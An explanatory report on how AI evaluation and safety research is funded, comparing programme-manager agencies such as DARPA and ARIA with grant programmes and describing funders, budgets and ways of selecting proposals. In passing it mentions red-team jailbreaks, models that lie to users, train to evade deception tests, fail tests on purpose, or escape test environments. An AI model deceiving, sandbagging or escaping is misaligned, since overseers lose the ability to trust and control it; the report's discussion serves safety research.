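# How AI evaluation and safety research are funded: programme-manager agencies and grant programmes

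## What is funded, who pays, and the two ways of deciding

AI developers test their own systems before and after release. Governments, foundations and companies also pay outside teams, mostly at universities, non-profits and small firms, to measure what AI systems can do, attack them to find faults, build tools for checking them and study why they behave as they do.

Some of this money passes through programme-manager agencies, which hire technical experts for fixed terms and let each of them design, select and steer a portfolio of projects. The best-known is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) follows its example. Much of the rest passes through grant programmes, in which a funder issues a call, researchers propose their own projects, and reviewers or a panel judge the proposals. The winners then largely run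 the work as they see fit. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) works mainly this way.

### Four kinds of work

Evaluation means using a defined test to measure what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A typical product is Inspect, a free software framework released in 2024 by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI models. A researcher writes a set of tasks and a scoring rule, runs a model on the tasks, and gets a result that another team can try to reproduce.

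Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its failures. Unlike an evaluator, who starts from fixed questions, a red team chooses a failure to cause and keeps changing its approach until it succeeds or runs out of time. It typically delivers a working attack, such as text that makes a chatbot comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and a record of how often the attack worked. Finding nothing shows little, since a better red team might have found something.

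Assurance covers the evidence, tools and services that let a third party judge whether a system meets stated requirements. The British agency ARIA, through its £59m *Safeguarded AI* programme, is building an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents write software along with a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. A machine can check the proof, so a buyer need not trust the agent that wrote it.

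Safety research looks for the causes of bad behaviour and ways to prevent it. GlossoGen, for example, is an open-source platform for studying the languages that AI agents evolve to communicate with each other. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation, launched it in September 2026 to keep such communication open to human monitoring, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of philanthropic funding in the field.

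These categories overlap. Suppose a team wants to detect when a language model is deceiving its user. Working out what deception looks like inside the model is safety research, and a scored test for it is an evaluation. Training a model to evade that test is red-teaming. If an auditor adopts the test to certify products, it becomes an assurance tool. The same work can therefore qualify for different sources of funding, depending on how the applicant describes it.

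### Why developers buy too little of it

Developers have the models, the staff and an obvious interest in products that work, but others still have to pay for some of the testing. The usual explanation is that a developer pays the whole cost of a good test and gets only part of the benefit.

Part of the benefit reaches others as knowledge. A published testing method is what economists call a public good, because one laboratory can use it without leaving less for the next, and the inventor cannot easily charge readers. Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow made this argument about research and invention in general around 1960. Another part of the benefit is the harm that testing prevents. If an untested system helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, and the developer bears only what lawsuits and departing customers cost it.

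An example with invented numbers shows how large a gap this can create. A developer is considering a deception test that costs £1m. Without the test, its model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does £100m of harm in total; with the test, the chance is 1%. The test therefore avoids £1m of expected harm, 30% of which the developer would have borne. The method is also worth £0.3m to the developer in later projects, and £0.2m to each of five rivals that read about it.

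| | Developer alone | Everyone, developer included |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | £0.3m | £1.0m |
| Later use of the method | £0.3m | £1.3m |
| Cost of the test | −£1.0m | −£1.0m |
| Net return | −£0.4m | +£1.3m |

A profit-seeking developer would not pay for the test, even though its value to society is more than twice its cost. A subsidy of a little over £0.4m would change that decision.

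The test might also find something embarrassing. If the chance of that is one in five, and publication would then cost the developer £1m in sales, its expected return falls by another £0.2m. Society loses much less, because most of those customers buy from someone else. The funder could raise its subsidy to £0.6m, but money alone would no longer solve the problem, because a developer that has taken the subsidy and run the test still gains by keeping a bad result quiet. This is the main reason for paying an outside team, which has no sales to lose, to run the test instead of the developer.

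In its budget plans, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) puts the long-run net benefit of public research and development at £8 for each pound spent, with £2 of private research money drawn in on average. These figures are averages across all fields of British public research, and the department citing them also spends the money. They offer little guidance on the returns to AI evaluation, where the largest part of the calculation is the cost of accidents that have not happened.

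Developers do pay for safety work, both in-house and external, and a serious accident could cost a company far more than the 30% share in the example. The argument implies only that they will pay too little, and the limited evidence on outside funding fits that. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the leading developers, set up an AI Safety Fund of "$10 million+" in October 2023. Manifund finds no new grantees in 2026 and judges that the fund is winding down. By comparison, Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12bn last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. But this comparison leaves out what developers spend on their own testing, which is probably much more than they spend on outside work.

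A public grant also buys nothing new if the developer would have run the test anyway. When the AI Security Institute opened its first Challenge Fund in March 2025, DSIT (2025) promised to prioritise innovations "that would not be realised without this support". That is the right criterion in principle, but the funder has to rely largely on the applicant's word, because the applicant knows much better what would happen without the money.

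### Grants, contracts, prizes and credits

A grant pays for proposed work. The recipient promises effort and an honest account of the outcome, and the funder carries the risk that the idea fails. For example, the Challenge Fund is a £5m programme that offers up to £200,000 per project, according to DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

Under a contract, the funder is a customer that specifies what it wants, and the supplier must deliver it. This works well for a known need, such as running an agreed test on twenty models by March, but poorly for a question whose answer nobody can specify in advance. Governments also use research contracts to give young firms a first customer. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, the British government set aside £80m for this kind of research procurement in its autumn 2026 Budget. techUK, a trade association, had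 lobbied for the money and welcomed it as help for smaller companies that struggle to sell to government.

The funder of a prize pays only after someone achieves the stated result. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has announced a prize of $5m to $20m for starting inspections between leading AI laboratories, aimed at risks such as a model escaping its test environment. The funder pays nothing for failed attempts, which makes a prize cheap if the goal is clear. But competitors carry the financial risk, and those without savings cannot enter. SFF evidently sees this difficulty, since Manifund notes that SFF will also consider ordinary grants to support prospective inspections.

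Compute credits let the holder use a company's machines or models without paying. They matter in this field because experiments on large models can cost more than the people who run them. For the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, OpenAI is to provide £100m in compute and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100m in model credits. Both will also give access to their models, and Anthropic will provide technical support. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* adds these credits to £100m of public money to reach backing of "up to £300mn". That total is generous because it counts credits as equal to cash. Credits can't pay salaries or buy a rival's product, they are usually priced at the donor's list price, and they cost the donor less than their face value to supply. The same caution applies to the chip-maker Nvidia's October 2026 commitment of compute "valued at $250 million" over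 five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

Programme managers and review panels can both use any of these instruments, including grants and contracts. ARIA's procurement pipeline (2025) lists a £55m biology programme, for 10 to 15 projects, as "Grant and/or Contract".

### Who pays

The table below lists nine of the main funders. The philanthropic figures come from Manifund, itself a small funder in the field, which describes many of them as best guesses from public information. The British figures come from DSIT. The totals for DARPA and NSF are rounded and a couple of years old, and serve only to show scale.

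| Funder | Given or directed in 2025 | Budgeted, planned or pledged | What the sums cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn for 2026 | 2025: two funds, for AI and for wider catastrophic risks. 2026: all catastrophic risks, including biosecurity |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m for 2026 (estimate) | "AI resilience", including biology and cybersecurity |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60m | $200m for 2026 (an aim it has since taken off its website) | AI; mostly other donors' money |
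| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34m | $63m recommended in its main 2026 round | Mostly risks from AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m for 2026 (estimate) | AI safety only |
| ARIA | – | £184m for 2025/26, £220m for 2026/27 | All fields of research |
| UK AI Security Institute | – | £66m for 2025/26, £60m for 2026/27 | Its own testing and research, and grants to others |
| DARPA | – | roughly $4bn (fiscal 2024) | All fields of research |
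| NSF | – | roughly $9bn (fiscal 2024) | All fields of research |

A dash marks a public body whose figure is a budget rather than a record of payments. DSIT warns that its plans are a guide and may not match what it spends.

Adding up the columns could count some money twice. Longview mostly recommends grants to wealthy donors, so its money can appear again under another funder's name. Some donors also fund more than one organisation in the table. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the main source of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz is also paying $29m of SFF's 2026 round. Manifund thinks that double counting does not change the broad picture. This is plausible because Coefficient accounts for about four-fifths of the money that the five foundations in the table gave or directed in 2025.

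How broadly each category is defined matters more than the overlap. Coefficient's $1bn covers more than AI safety, so comparing it with the $409m for 2025 would overstate the growth. Coefficient gives a narrower figure for 2025 of $351m committed to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. That figure is a total of commitments, and a three-year grant may take three years to pay out.

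Funders can pledge far more than they have paid out. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815m across all its programmes by late September 2026 and had paid out nearly $200m, according to press figures that Manifund cites. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130m in grants for AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November.

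AI safety is a very small part of what DARPA and NSF each fund, so their totals are almost useless for judging how much they spend on it. The size of a single award is a better guide. AI Forge, a joint programme of the two agencies, offers university teams about $1.5m each for one year's work on topics such as interpretability and control. The UK Institute's American counterpart, which does direct government testing, has a yearly budget of just $10m, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint.

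HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announces an additional £120m for the AI Security Institute, but the line on the Institute does not give a period for the money. If it is spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would raise the Institute's planned budget from £60m to £100m a year. If it all came in one year, it would triple that year's budget.

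CNA put the whole package at around £600m, and the items in its report add up to £621m. After the Budget, techUK counted more than £700m. Most of the difference comes from a £60m AI Pathfinder Fund that CNA did not list and a further £20m for research procurement. Neither total measures spending on AI safety, because the package also includes £165m for biosecurity, £130m for cyber defence, a chip design academy and money for regional mayors. The £120m for the Institute is the only large item that clearly pays for evaluating AI systems.

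### One project, two funders

The two models of deciding are ideal types, which keep the important features of real institutions and leave out their compromises. The easiest way to compare them is to follow one imaginary project through both. Four university researchers believe they can tell when a language model is lying by reading its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

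At the programme-manager agency, the work starts before the four researchers are involved. The agency hires an engineer for four years. She spends her first six months talking to developers, auditors and people who think the idea is hopeless, then sets a target: a detector that catches nine in ten lies, with at most one false alarm per hundred honest answers, on models its builders have never seen. She assigns some teams to build detectors, one to train models that lie on purpose, to give the detectors lies to catch, and another only to test.

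The four researchers apply to build a detector. Outside experts comment on the proposal, and two of the experts dislike it. The manager funds it anyway because she wants variety and its method differs from those of the other teams she has picked. Under the agreement, the team receives the money in phases, each tied to a milestone, meaning a result promised by a date.

After a year, the testing team runs every detector on hidden models. The researchers' detector catches eight lies in ten on models like those they built it with, but does barely better than chance on unfamiliar ones. The manager could end the project at this continue-or-stop decision, but she instead pairs the researchers with a rival group whose detector is slow but works on unfamiliar models. She moves money from a third team to pay for the joint work. Two years later, the final report compares the joint detector with the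 original target, and an auditing firm that she recruited in the first year is already trying out the software.

In the grant programme, the researchers start the process. They have a promising early result and find a call for proposals on "AI security and safety". They write a ten-page proposal. Three reviewers score it, and one doubts the method will work on unfamiliar models. A panel ranks all the applications and places this one just above the funding cutoff. The researchers receive a two-year grant and must send the funder a short report each year.

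In the ninth month, the researchers discover that the detector fails on unfamiliar models. The funder does not ask about it. The lead researcher finds the failure more interesting than the detector, because the models seem to represent a lie differently when they are playing a character. She drops the detector and spends the remaining fifteen months studying this difference. Her final report describes a finding that was not in the application, and the team also publishes a paper and free code. Auditors can choose whether to use the work.

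Both projects met the same obstacle. In one, the funder's programme manager decided how to respond, and in the other, the researcher did. Much of the disagreement about the two models is about whom to trust with that decision, and the answer plausibly depends on the research problem. The manager sees all the teams at once and can combine their work, which no single grant-holder can do. But her mistakes can affect every team. If outright lying turns out to matter less than a model's habit of leaving things out, all her teams have spent three years on the wrong target. Independent grant-holders would have chosen more varied targets. Several would have produced papers that nobody needed, but some would have studied omission from the start.

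In practice, funders mix the two. Coefficient, the largest private funder in the field, usually finds grantees through its staff's own research rather than applications, which gives staff something like a programme manager's freedom to select. SFF gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to approve fast grants, a form of regranting, and runs a slower joint process for its main rounds. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. A researcher with a good idea but no connections therefore cannot count on an open call, even in a year when pledges total hundreds of millions of dollars.

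## How the research problem is set, and who sets it

A programme-manager agency hires a programme manager before it chooses a research problem. DARPA recruits its programme managers from universities, companies and government laboratories, usually for three to five years. Jinendra Ranka, who held the job from 2008 to 2013, came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory with minimal management experience. He had never worked directly on a DARPA programme and knew little about the agency beyond the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. DARPA evidently cared more about his technical judgement than about his management experience.

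The fixed term keeps the agency's knowledge of a field current. It also gives managers a reason to hurry, because a manager who spends two of her four years choosing a problem will leave before the results arrive. But it means she will soon return to the field she has been funding, and may favour the people and ideas she expects to work with next. That risk is probably higher in AI safety than in most fields, because it is a small field and many of the best candidates have worked for the developers.

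The new manager starts with a draft thesis, which argues that some capability is now within reach and that a particular set of projects would achieve it. She tries it out on people in the field and holds workshops for researchers who would not otherwise meet. At DARPA she then takes the revised thesis to the head of her technical office and to the agency's director, who decides whether to fund it. The agency publishes a call for proposals only after the director has approved the funding. The call divides the problem into technical areas, and teams can bid for each one separately.

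In *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, Patrick Windham describes the agency as a mix of top-down and bottom-up, but mostly "bottom-up". The director and deputy director name broad areas they think important. Programme managers then consult researchers and propose specific programmes for the director's approval.

### The Heilmeier questions

Every proposed programme at DARPA has to answer eight questions, which DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* attributes to George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977. The table applies them to an invented programme with invented numbers. The programme addresses a problem that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) raised in a call for work on evaluating AI capabilities. Outside evaluators have limited access to developers' models, and tighter security will make access harder.

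| Question | A manager's answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Let an outside team test a company's secret AI model, without the company seeing the questions or the team being able to copy the model. |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Evaluators mostly send questions over the internet. The company can read them, and the evaluators cannot look inside the model. |
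| What is new, and why should it work? | Some AI chips can run a model while hiding its data from the machine's owner. Both sides could load their secrets into one sealed machine and take out only the score. |
| Who cares? | Regulators, insurers and buyers, who now rely on tests that the developer could have prepared for. |
| What are the risks? | Someone breaks the seal. The company loads a tamer model than the one it sells. No developer agrees to take part. |
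| How much will it cost? | £25m. |
| How long will it take? | Three years. |
| What are the mid-term and final exams? | Mid-term: evaluators reproduce known results on a public model, while a red team spends a month trying to steal the model and the questions. Final: the same with the newest models of two developers, plus proof that customers get those same models. |

The exams make "better access for evaluators" specific enough that a project can clearly fail, for example by requiring a design to survive a month of attack. Writing the final exam also reveals a task that the stated aim leaves out, which is checking that the tested model is the one on sale. The manager now has four technical areas (the sealed machine, the testing software, the attack team and the identity check), and she knows she must win over two developers before she launches anything.

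The eight questions work less well for research without a clear end point. A manager who wants to know why models deceive people would struggle to write a final exam, because finding the right measure of deception is part of the research. The questions also don't cover whether a different programme would do more good with the same £25m.

Agencies modelled on DARPA have adopted the questions, and some have added to them. ARPA-H (2024), the American health research agency, also asks how a programme will address cost and accessibility, and how people might misperceive or misuse it. The question about misuse would be a sensible addition for AI evaluation, because a detailed test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon could also help someone train a model to pass it.

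### ARIA's version

ARIA's programme directors each define an "opportunity space" before they develop a thesis. This is an area that ARIA considers important, underexplored and ripe for breakthroughs. Each director then develops one programme within that space, with help from technical specialists on its scientific content. *Building for breakthroughs* (2025), ARIA's corporate plan, lists seven programmes with budgets from nearly £50m to £81m. The first directors arrived in 2023, eight more joined in April 2025, and a third group is due to start in May 2027.

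ARIA publishes its theses and asks for criticism, and its programme directors hold workshops from the earliest stages. Once a call is open, ARIA bars its staff, including programme directors, from meeting potential applicants one to one, to keep the competition fair. A researcher who thinks the director has chosen the wrong problem therefore needs to object before the call opens.

An ARIA programme must aim at a capability that would change people's view of what is possible or valuable, has the potential for massive social and economic returns, and is unlikely to appear without ARIA's intervention. The last requirement has no counterpart among Heilmeier's questions and is the hardest to apply to AI. Companies are spending heavily on agents that write and check software, so a capability that looked neglected when the director wrote the thesis may be on sale before the funded teams finish.

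*Safeguarded AI*, which came out of an opportunity space called "Mathematics for Safe AI", is an example of how a director divides a problem. In the version of the thesis that ARIA published in May 2026, one technical area covers tools and another covers their use. Under tools, some teams work on a mathematical language for describing systems, such as power grids, and the conditions that make them safe. Others build the database in which AI agents store and check their proofs, and the software people use to inspect the agents' work. A further group studies how the people a system affects can have a say in what counts as safe. The applications teams try the tools on real problems, starting with cybersecurity.

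These parts have to fit together. The database must be able to hold whatever the language can express, and a proof is useless to a grid operator who can't tell what it assumes. The programme is also a bet that category theory (the mathematics of how structures relate and combine) can provide the common language. A researcher who thinks existing modelling languages are good enough would have little to offer the theory teams, however good her work.

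David Dalrymple led the programme at its launch in 2024. Nora Ammann, its current director, rewrote the thesis after AI advanced faster than ARIA had expected.

### How a grant programme writes a call

The staff of a grant programme also decide what to ask for, but they define less of the problem. Coefficient Giving's call for technical AI safety research lists research areas, with eligibility criteria and suggested projects for each. An applicant picks an area and submits a short expression of interest. She chooses the exact research question, and no one expects her results to combine with those of other projects.

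Some calls leave the topic partly open. Open Philanthropy's call on AI governance listed subject areas but promised to consider "exceptional proposals" outside them if they helped to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The word "exceptional" implies a higher bar for unlisted ideas. Applicants can also take a list of suggested projects as a hint and adjust their plans to match it. Even a loose call therefore has some of the effect of a thesis, although nobody has had to defend its choice of topics.

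The most open approach is for a funder to state its mission and wait for applications. EA Funds, which runs several small philanthropic funds, does this with its new Transformative AI Fund. The fund accepts applications from anyone at any time, and argues that this finds "projects nobody thought to ask for". It expects that it would not have known to solicit a meaningful share of its best grants. This is the fund's forecast about its own method, but the reasoning is sound, since a funder can only request projects it has already thought of.

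The drawback of grant programmes is that nobody plans the projects as a whole. Reviewers usually judge proposals one at a time, so even if each decision is reasonable, they can easily fund three teams to build similar tests of the same skill and none to build the secure machine that all three would need to run them.

### Project Tailwind and the published wish list

A foundation can also publish a list of what it wants built and look for people to build it. Coefficient Giving did this in September 2026 with Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations. Its premise is that there are basic problems "that no one owns". *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and incident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors and deposit insurance.

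Each idea on the list has the endorsement of a grantmaker who has thought about the problem and wants to fund a solution. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* adds that the list "isn't close to comprehensive", and founders may pitch ideas of their own. In Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the money comes in three sizes:

- $200,000 to $2m over 9 to 18 months, to develop an idea and put together a team;
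- $2m to $20m over 18 to 36 months, to launch and expand an organisation;
- $20m to more than $200m, for a new organisation with an outstanding founding team or an established one that wants to grow.

Promising candidates submit a proposal, and the strongest may go straight to a short pitch meeting. Software filters out submissions that appear AI-generated or have no direct connection to catastrophic risks from AI, and Coefficient Giving does not expect to answer everyone. It is also paying a bounty for successful referrals and setting up a network of talent scouts. In its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of this work writes that when the team thinks an organisation should exist and doesn't, "we consider it part of our jobs to help create it".

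Here the grantmaker identifies the gap, as an agency's programme manager would, but the founder it funds designs the organisation and decides how to run it. Erica Fuchs, who studies technology policy at Carnegie Mellon University, separates the source of an idea from control over its execution in a set of slides, *ARPA* (2019). At DARPA, the idea serves the agency's mission, and the agency's staff have power over the work. At the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which backs individual biomedical scientists, the investigators choose the problem and are free to pursue it. Tailwind's listed ideas combine a problem from the funder with freedom for the founder, so a funder can set problems as an agency does without also managing the work like one.

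Tailwind is too new to have results. An earlier funder, the Future Fund (2022), tried to get outsiders to help write such a list. The foundation, which was financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered $5,000 for each project idea it liked enough to add. The fund ended when FTX collapsed that November, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the ideas were good.

### Does one expert set better problems than a field?

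The case for the expert is strongest where the parts of the work have to fit together. In the sealed-machine programme, the chip designers need to know what software the evaluators will run, and the attackers need a working machine by a certain date. Fifty independent grants might produce excellent chips and tests that do not work together, and no grant-holder could order the others to change. Researchers do coordinate through conferences and shared standards, but this tends to be slow when nobody is responsible for it.

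*Rethinking the role of the state in technology development* (Fuchs, 2010) examines how programme managers worked in one DARPA office, the Microsystems Technology Office, from 1992 to 2008. Fuchs found that managers stayed in constant contact with researchers and noticed when separate groups were converging on a theme. They matched the theme to a military need, introduced people who did not know each other, and backed competing approaches. Fuchs calls this "embedded network governance", in which the official works inside the researchers' network and changes the direction of research largely by changing who works with whom.

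On this account, the manager gets most of her ideas from the field and adds a view across groups and the money to act on it. The contrast between an expert and a field is therefore partly false. An expert who wrote a thesis alone would have DARPA's authority but lack its main source of information.

Fuchs's study covers much of Tony Tether's directorship of DARPA, which ran from 2001 to 2009. Tether changed the agency so much that critics declared the old DARPA dead, but Fuchs found that the managers' informal practices survived. This is decent evidence that the practices do not depend on a particular director or organisational structure, which matters to anyone hoping to copy them.

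*A Role for the State in Influencing the Technological Frontier?* (Fuchs, 2015) isn't evidence that managers choose better problems than a review panel would. It draws on archives, participant observation and oral histories, which are good for showing how something works, but people who tell the history of their own programmes tend to remember the introductions that proved useful. More importantly, there was no comparable field in which a panel set the problems over the same years. The office Fuchs studied also worked on physical components for a military customer that knew roughly what it needed. AI safety has no such customer, and its experts disagree about which dangers are real, so a manager has much less to compare the emerging themes with.

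That disagreement makes it riskier to depend on one person's theory. If the bet on category theory fails, much of the theoretical work in *Safeguarded AI* loses its purpose at once. DARPA can tolerate such a failure because it has around 100 programme managers, whose mistakes are unlikely to coincide. ARIA's first two groups of directors total about 16 people across all of science, and few work on AI safety. Both agencies also accept ideas that fit no programme. DARPA's technical offices run general calls, and ARIA offers "opportunity seeds", smaller awards within an opportunity space that need not follow the director's thesis. These help, but the main budget still goes to work that follows the thesis.

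A single expert therefore looks like the better choice for tools and infrastructure, where people broadly agree on what is needed and the hard part is making the parts work together. An open call is safer for research into why models misbehave, because the most useful question may be one that nobody has asked yet.

Philanthropy for AI safety leaves little room for such questions. Six of the 13 funders in Manifund's overview take general applications. Those six expect to give about $142m in 2026, less than 8% of the roughly $1.85bn expected from all 13. Excluding Coefficient, their share is still only about 17%. Specific calls bring in some more outside ideas, but most of the money depends on what a fairly small number of grantmakers think of. This dependence is the main weakness of the programme-manager model. The model's main strength is making different teams' work fit together, which these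 grantmakers usually don't provide because it is part of the job for few of them.

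## How projects are selected, and what selection does to risky proposals

Suppose a funder can afford one more project on AI evaluation and has two proposals left. Proposal A would update a respected test of dangerous chemistry knowledge for this year's models. Proposal B would look inside a model for signs that it is failing a test on purpose. Three reviewers score both proposals from 1 to 5. Proposal A gets three 4s, while Proposal B gets two 5s and a 1 from a reviewer who thinks the method cannot work.

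The winner depends on how the funder combines the scores.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4 | 3.67 | A |
| Lowest score | 4 | 1 | A |
| Middle score (median) | 4 | 5 | B |
| Highest score | 4 | 5 | B |

If one of three reviewers gives a proposal a 1, its average cannot exceed 3.67 even if the other two give it 5s, so it will lose to a proposal with three 4s. Under the highest-score rule, one reviewer who strongly backs a proposal (a champion) can get it selected despite any objection. Funders in and around AI safety use four main selection procedures, and B's chances differ a good deal between them.

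### Panel review

Most grant programmes come closest to the averaging rule. The clearest example in AI safety is NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which offered $20m over two years for research on making systems with machine-learning components safe. NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5m grant towards the programme. Universities and non-profits could apply for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5m over four years if they also planned experiments on an actual system.

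Under the call's rules, an NSF programme officer sends each proposal to outside experts, usually between three and ten, who rate it and write comments, either separately or as a panel. The officer weighs their advice and makes a recommendation to a division director, who decides. The philanthropic partners could watch the process and read anonymised reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. The partners helped choose the subject but gave up any vote on the projects. This protected applicants from the partners' preferences but left the partners' knowledge of the field unused.

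In the first round, NSF made 11 awards worth $10.9m, or about $1m each. Most were for research on robots, vehicles, power grids and other systems that act in the physical world. Only two, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois, deal mainly with generative AI.

The call for proposals explains much of this. Applicants had to show how they would produce rigorous evidence that a system meets a precise safety specification, which is much easier for a power grid than for a chatbot. The call also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, which excluded most red-teaming. NSF does not publish rejected proposals, so we can't tell from the list of awards how much the reviewers narrowed the choice further. The final deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF now lists the programme as archived. AI Forge, which NSF runs jointly with DARPA, covers some of the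 same topics.

A panel that ranked by average score would fund proposal A. The programme officer could still recommend B, because the reviewers only advise. But a public funder that passes over its top-scoring proposals can expect complaints about fairness, and an officer who wants to avoid them will follow the ranking.

### A programme director's choice

ARPA-E, the US energy department's counterpart to DARPA, also asks outsiders to score proposals, but it expects its programme directors to use their own judgement. Each director designs a programme and recommends which projects to fund. Programmes are typically worth $10m to nearly $50m, according to ARPA-E's job notice *Program Director*. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found in a 2017 assessment that the agency considers what each project could achieve if it succeeded and does not stick strictly to the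 reviewers' ranking.

Peer review of grant proposals in the US began in the 1940s, when a grants manager at the Office of Naval Research who felt unqualified to judge a proposal would post it to a colleague and then telephone for an opinion. Political pressure later moved more of the decision from staff to reviewers, according to *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024). That study is the main evidence on what happens when staff keep the decision.

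At ARPA-E, outside experts first comment on short concept papers, and the agency encourages some applicants to write full proposals. New reviewers score the full proposals for impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Applicants can reply to the reviews. The programme director reads everything and makes a recommendation to the agency's director, who nearly always accepts it. A programme director with a conflict of interest hands the proposal to a colleague.

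ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but is not bound by them, so Goldstein and Kearney could compare the programme directors' choices with a strict ranking by score. They had data on 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. ARPA-E selected 31% of them. For each programme, the researchers ranked the proposals by average score and drew a line at the number the agency had selected. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% came from below the line, meaning that directors had chosen them over proposals with higher scores. If the directors had ignored scores, the share would have been about 69%, so they agreed with reviewers more often than chance would predict.

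They also tended to favour proposals that divided reviewers. Between two proposals with the same average score, the one with more spread in its scores was more likely to win, by about 14 percentage points for each extra point of standard deviation (a measure of spread). For the two proposals above, Goldstein and Kearney's estimates imply that A's higher average raises its chance of winning by about 8 percentage points and the disagreement over B raises B's by about 32, so B is much more likely to win.

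That calculation is only a rough guide, because B's scores are spread nearly as widely as any in the data, and the effect of spread is not statistically significant among proposals with at least three reviews. There is stronger evidence that one very high score helped a proposal and that one very low score did little harm. Reviewers used the word "creative" in only 2% of reviews, but a proposal that one in three of its reviewers called creative was about 13 percentage points more likely to win funding than another with the same average score.

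These findings are correlations, so the directors may have read the reviews and sided with the champions, or reached the same view without them. In interviews, several directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments. Some discounted reviewers who were judging outside their own field. Directors also wanted a mix of technical approaches, which a reviewer who sees only a handful of proposals cannot judge. If B were the only proposal about models that fail on purpose, a director might fund it for that reason alone.

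### Regranting

Regranting removes the committee. On Manifund's platform, applicants post their proposals in public, and individuals with budgets, called regrantors, can each fund a project on their own. In the first ten months of 2026, the platform distributed about $7m to roughly 167 projects, an average of about $42,000 each, although this includes money from ordinary donors. Having a panel of experts review a grant of that size could cost a large fraction of the grant.

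The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes its fast grants, called Speculation Grants, in the same way. The roughly 40 "Speculators" who approve them now have about $20m between them, up from $4m. Proposal B needs only one of them to like it, and a Speculator who would have given it a 1 cannot stop the grant.

SFF later values each Speculator's grants in its main funding round, and her future budget rises or falls with the result. The *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* calls this the "settlement" of impact futures. This arrangement gives Speculators a reason to choose carefully, but it also rewards them for predicting which grants will do well in the main round. A Speculator who believes in B but expects it to do badly there risks her future budget by backing it.

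The two have mostly agreed so far. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $6.15m that Speculators had already paid out, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Speculators had also paid the organisations concerned $0.59m more than the round recommended, about 9% of the total they paid. But both groups work for the same fund, so their agreement is weak evidence that the grants did any good.

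Speculators also control entry to the main round, because only applicants who win a Speculation Grant are guaranteed consideration. SFF says more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one.

### Combining several people's valuations

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses the S-Process, short for "simulation process", in its main rounds. The funders appoint recommenders for each round. SFF describes a version with six recommenders on its website, but in 2026 there were twelve across three tracks. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollar to each applicant would do and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. Software then simulates how the money would be divided if the funders let the recommenders allocate it. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates.

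A simplified example shows why this differs from a vote. Three recommenders control $100,000 each, and the reviewers' scores are used as the value of the first dollar given to each project. Projects A and B could each use up to $300,000, and the value of another dollar falls steadily to zero as a project's funding approaches that sum. Each recommender gives each dollar to the project where she thinks it will do the most good, taking into account what the others have given.

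The third recommender gives everything to A. The other two fund B first, then divide the rest of their money between A and B once they value another dollar for B no more than another dollar for A. B ends up with about $167,000 and A with about $133,000. If the fund had averaged the three valuations first and then divided the money, A would have received more than B, about $157,000 to $143,000.

The third recommender dislikes B, but B loses only her share of the funding. SFF intends this result. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes a design that favours projects at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone is excited about. In the real process, the funders also enter their own valuations and can make grants that the process did not endorse.

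### When each rule is right

Averaging works well when reviewers are estimating the same thing and make independent mistakes, because their errors tend to cancel out. A 5 is then as likely to be a mistake as a 1. If A and B are both routine software projects that will turn out slightly more or slightly less useful, the funder should choose A.

The champion's rule makes sense when most of the value comes from a few large successes. Suppose a project like A reliably does £2m worth of good, while a project like B has a one-in-ten chance of doing £30m worth and otherwise does nothing. B does £3m worth of good on average, so it is the better choice. But a funder that makes one such grant has a 90% chance of getting nothing. If it makes 20 independent grants like this, the chance that all of them fail drops to 12%. The rule is therefore less risky for a large agency than for a small fund.

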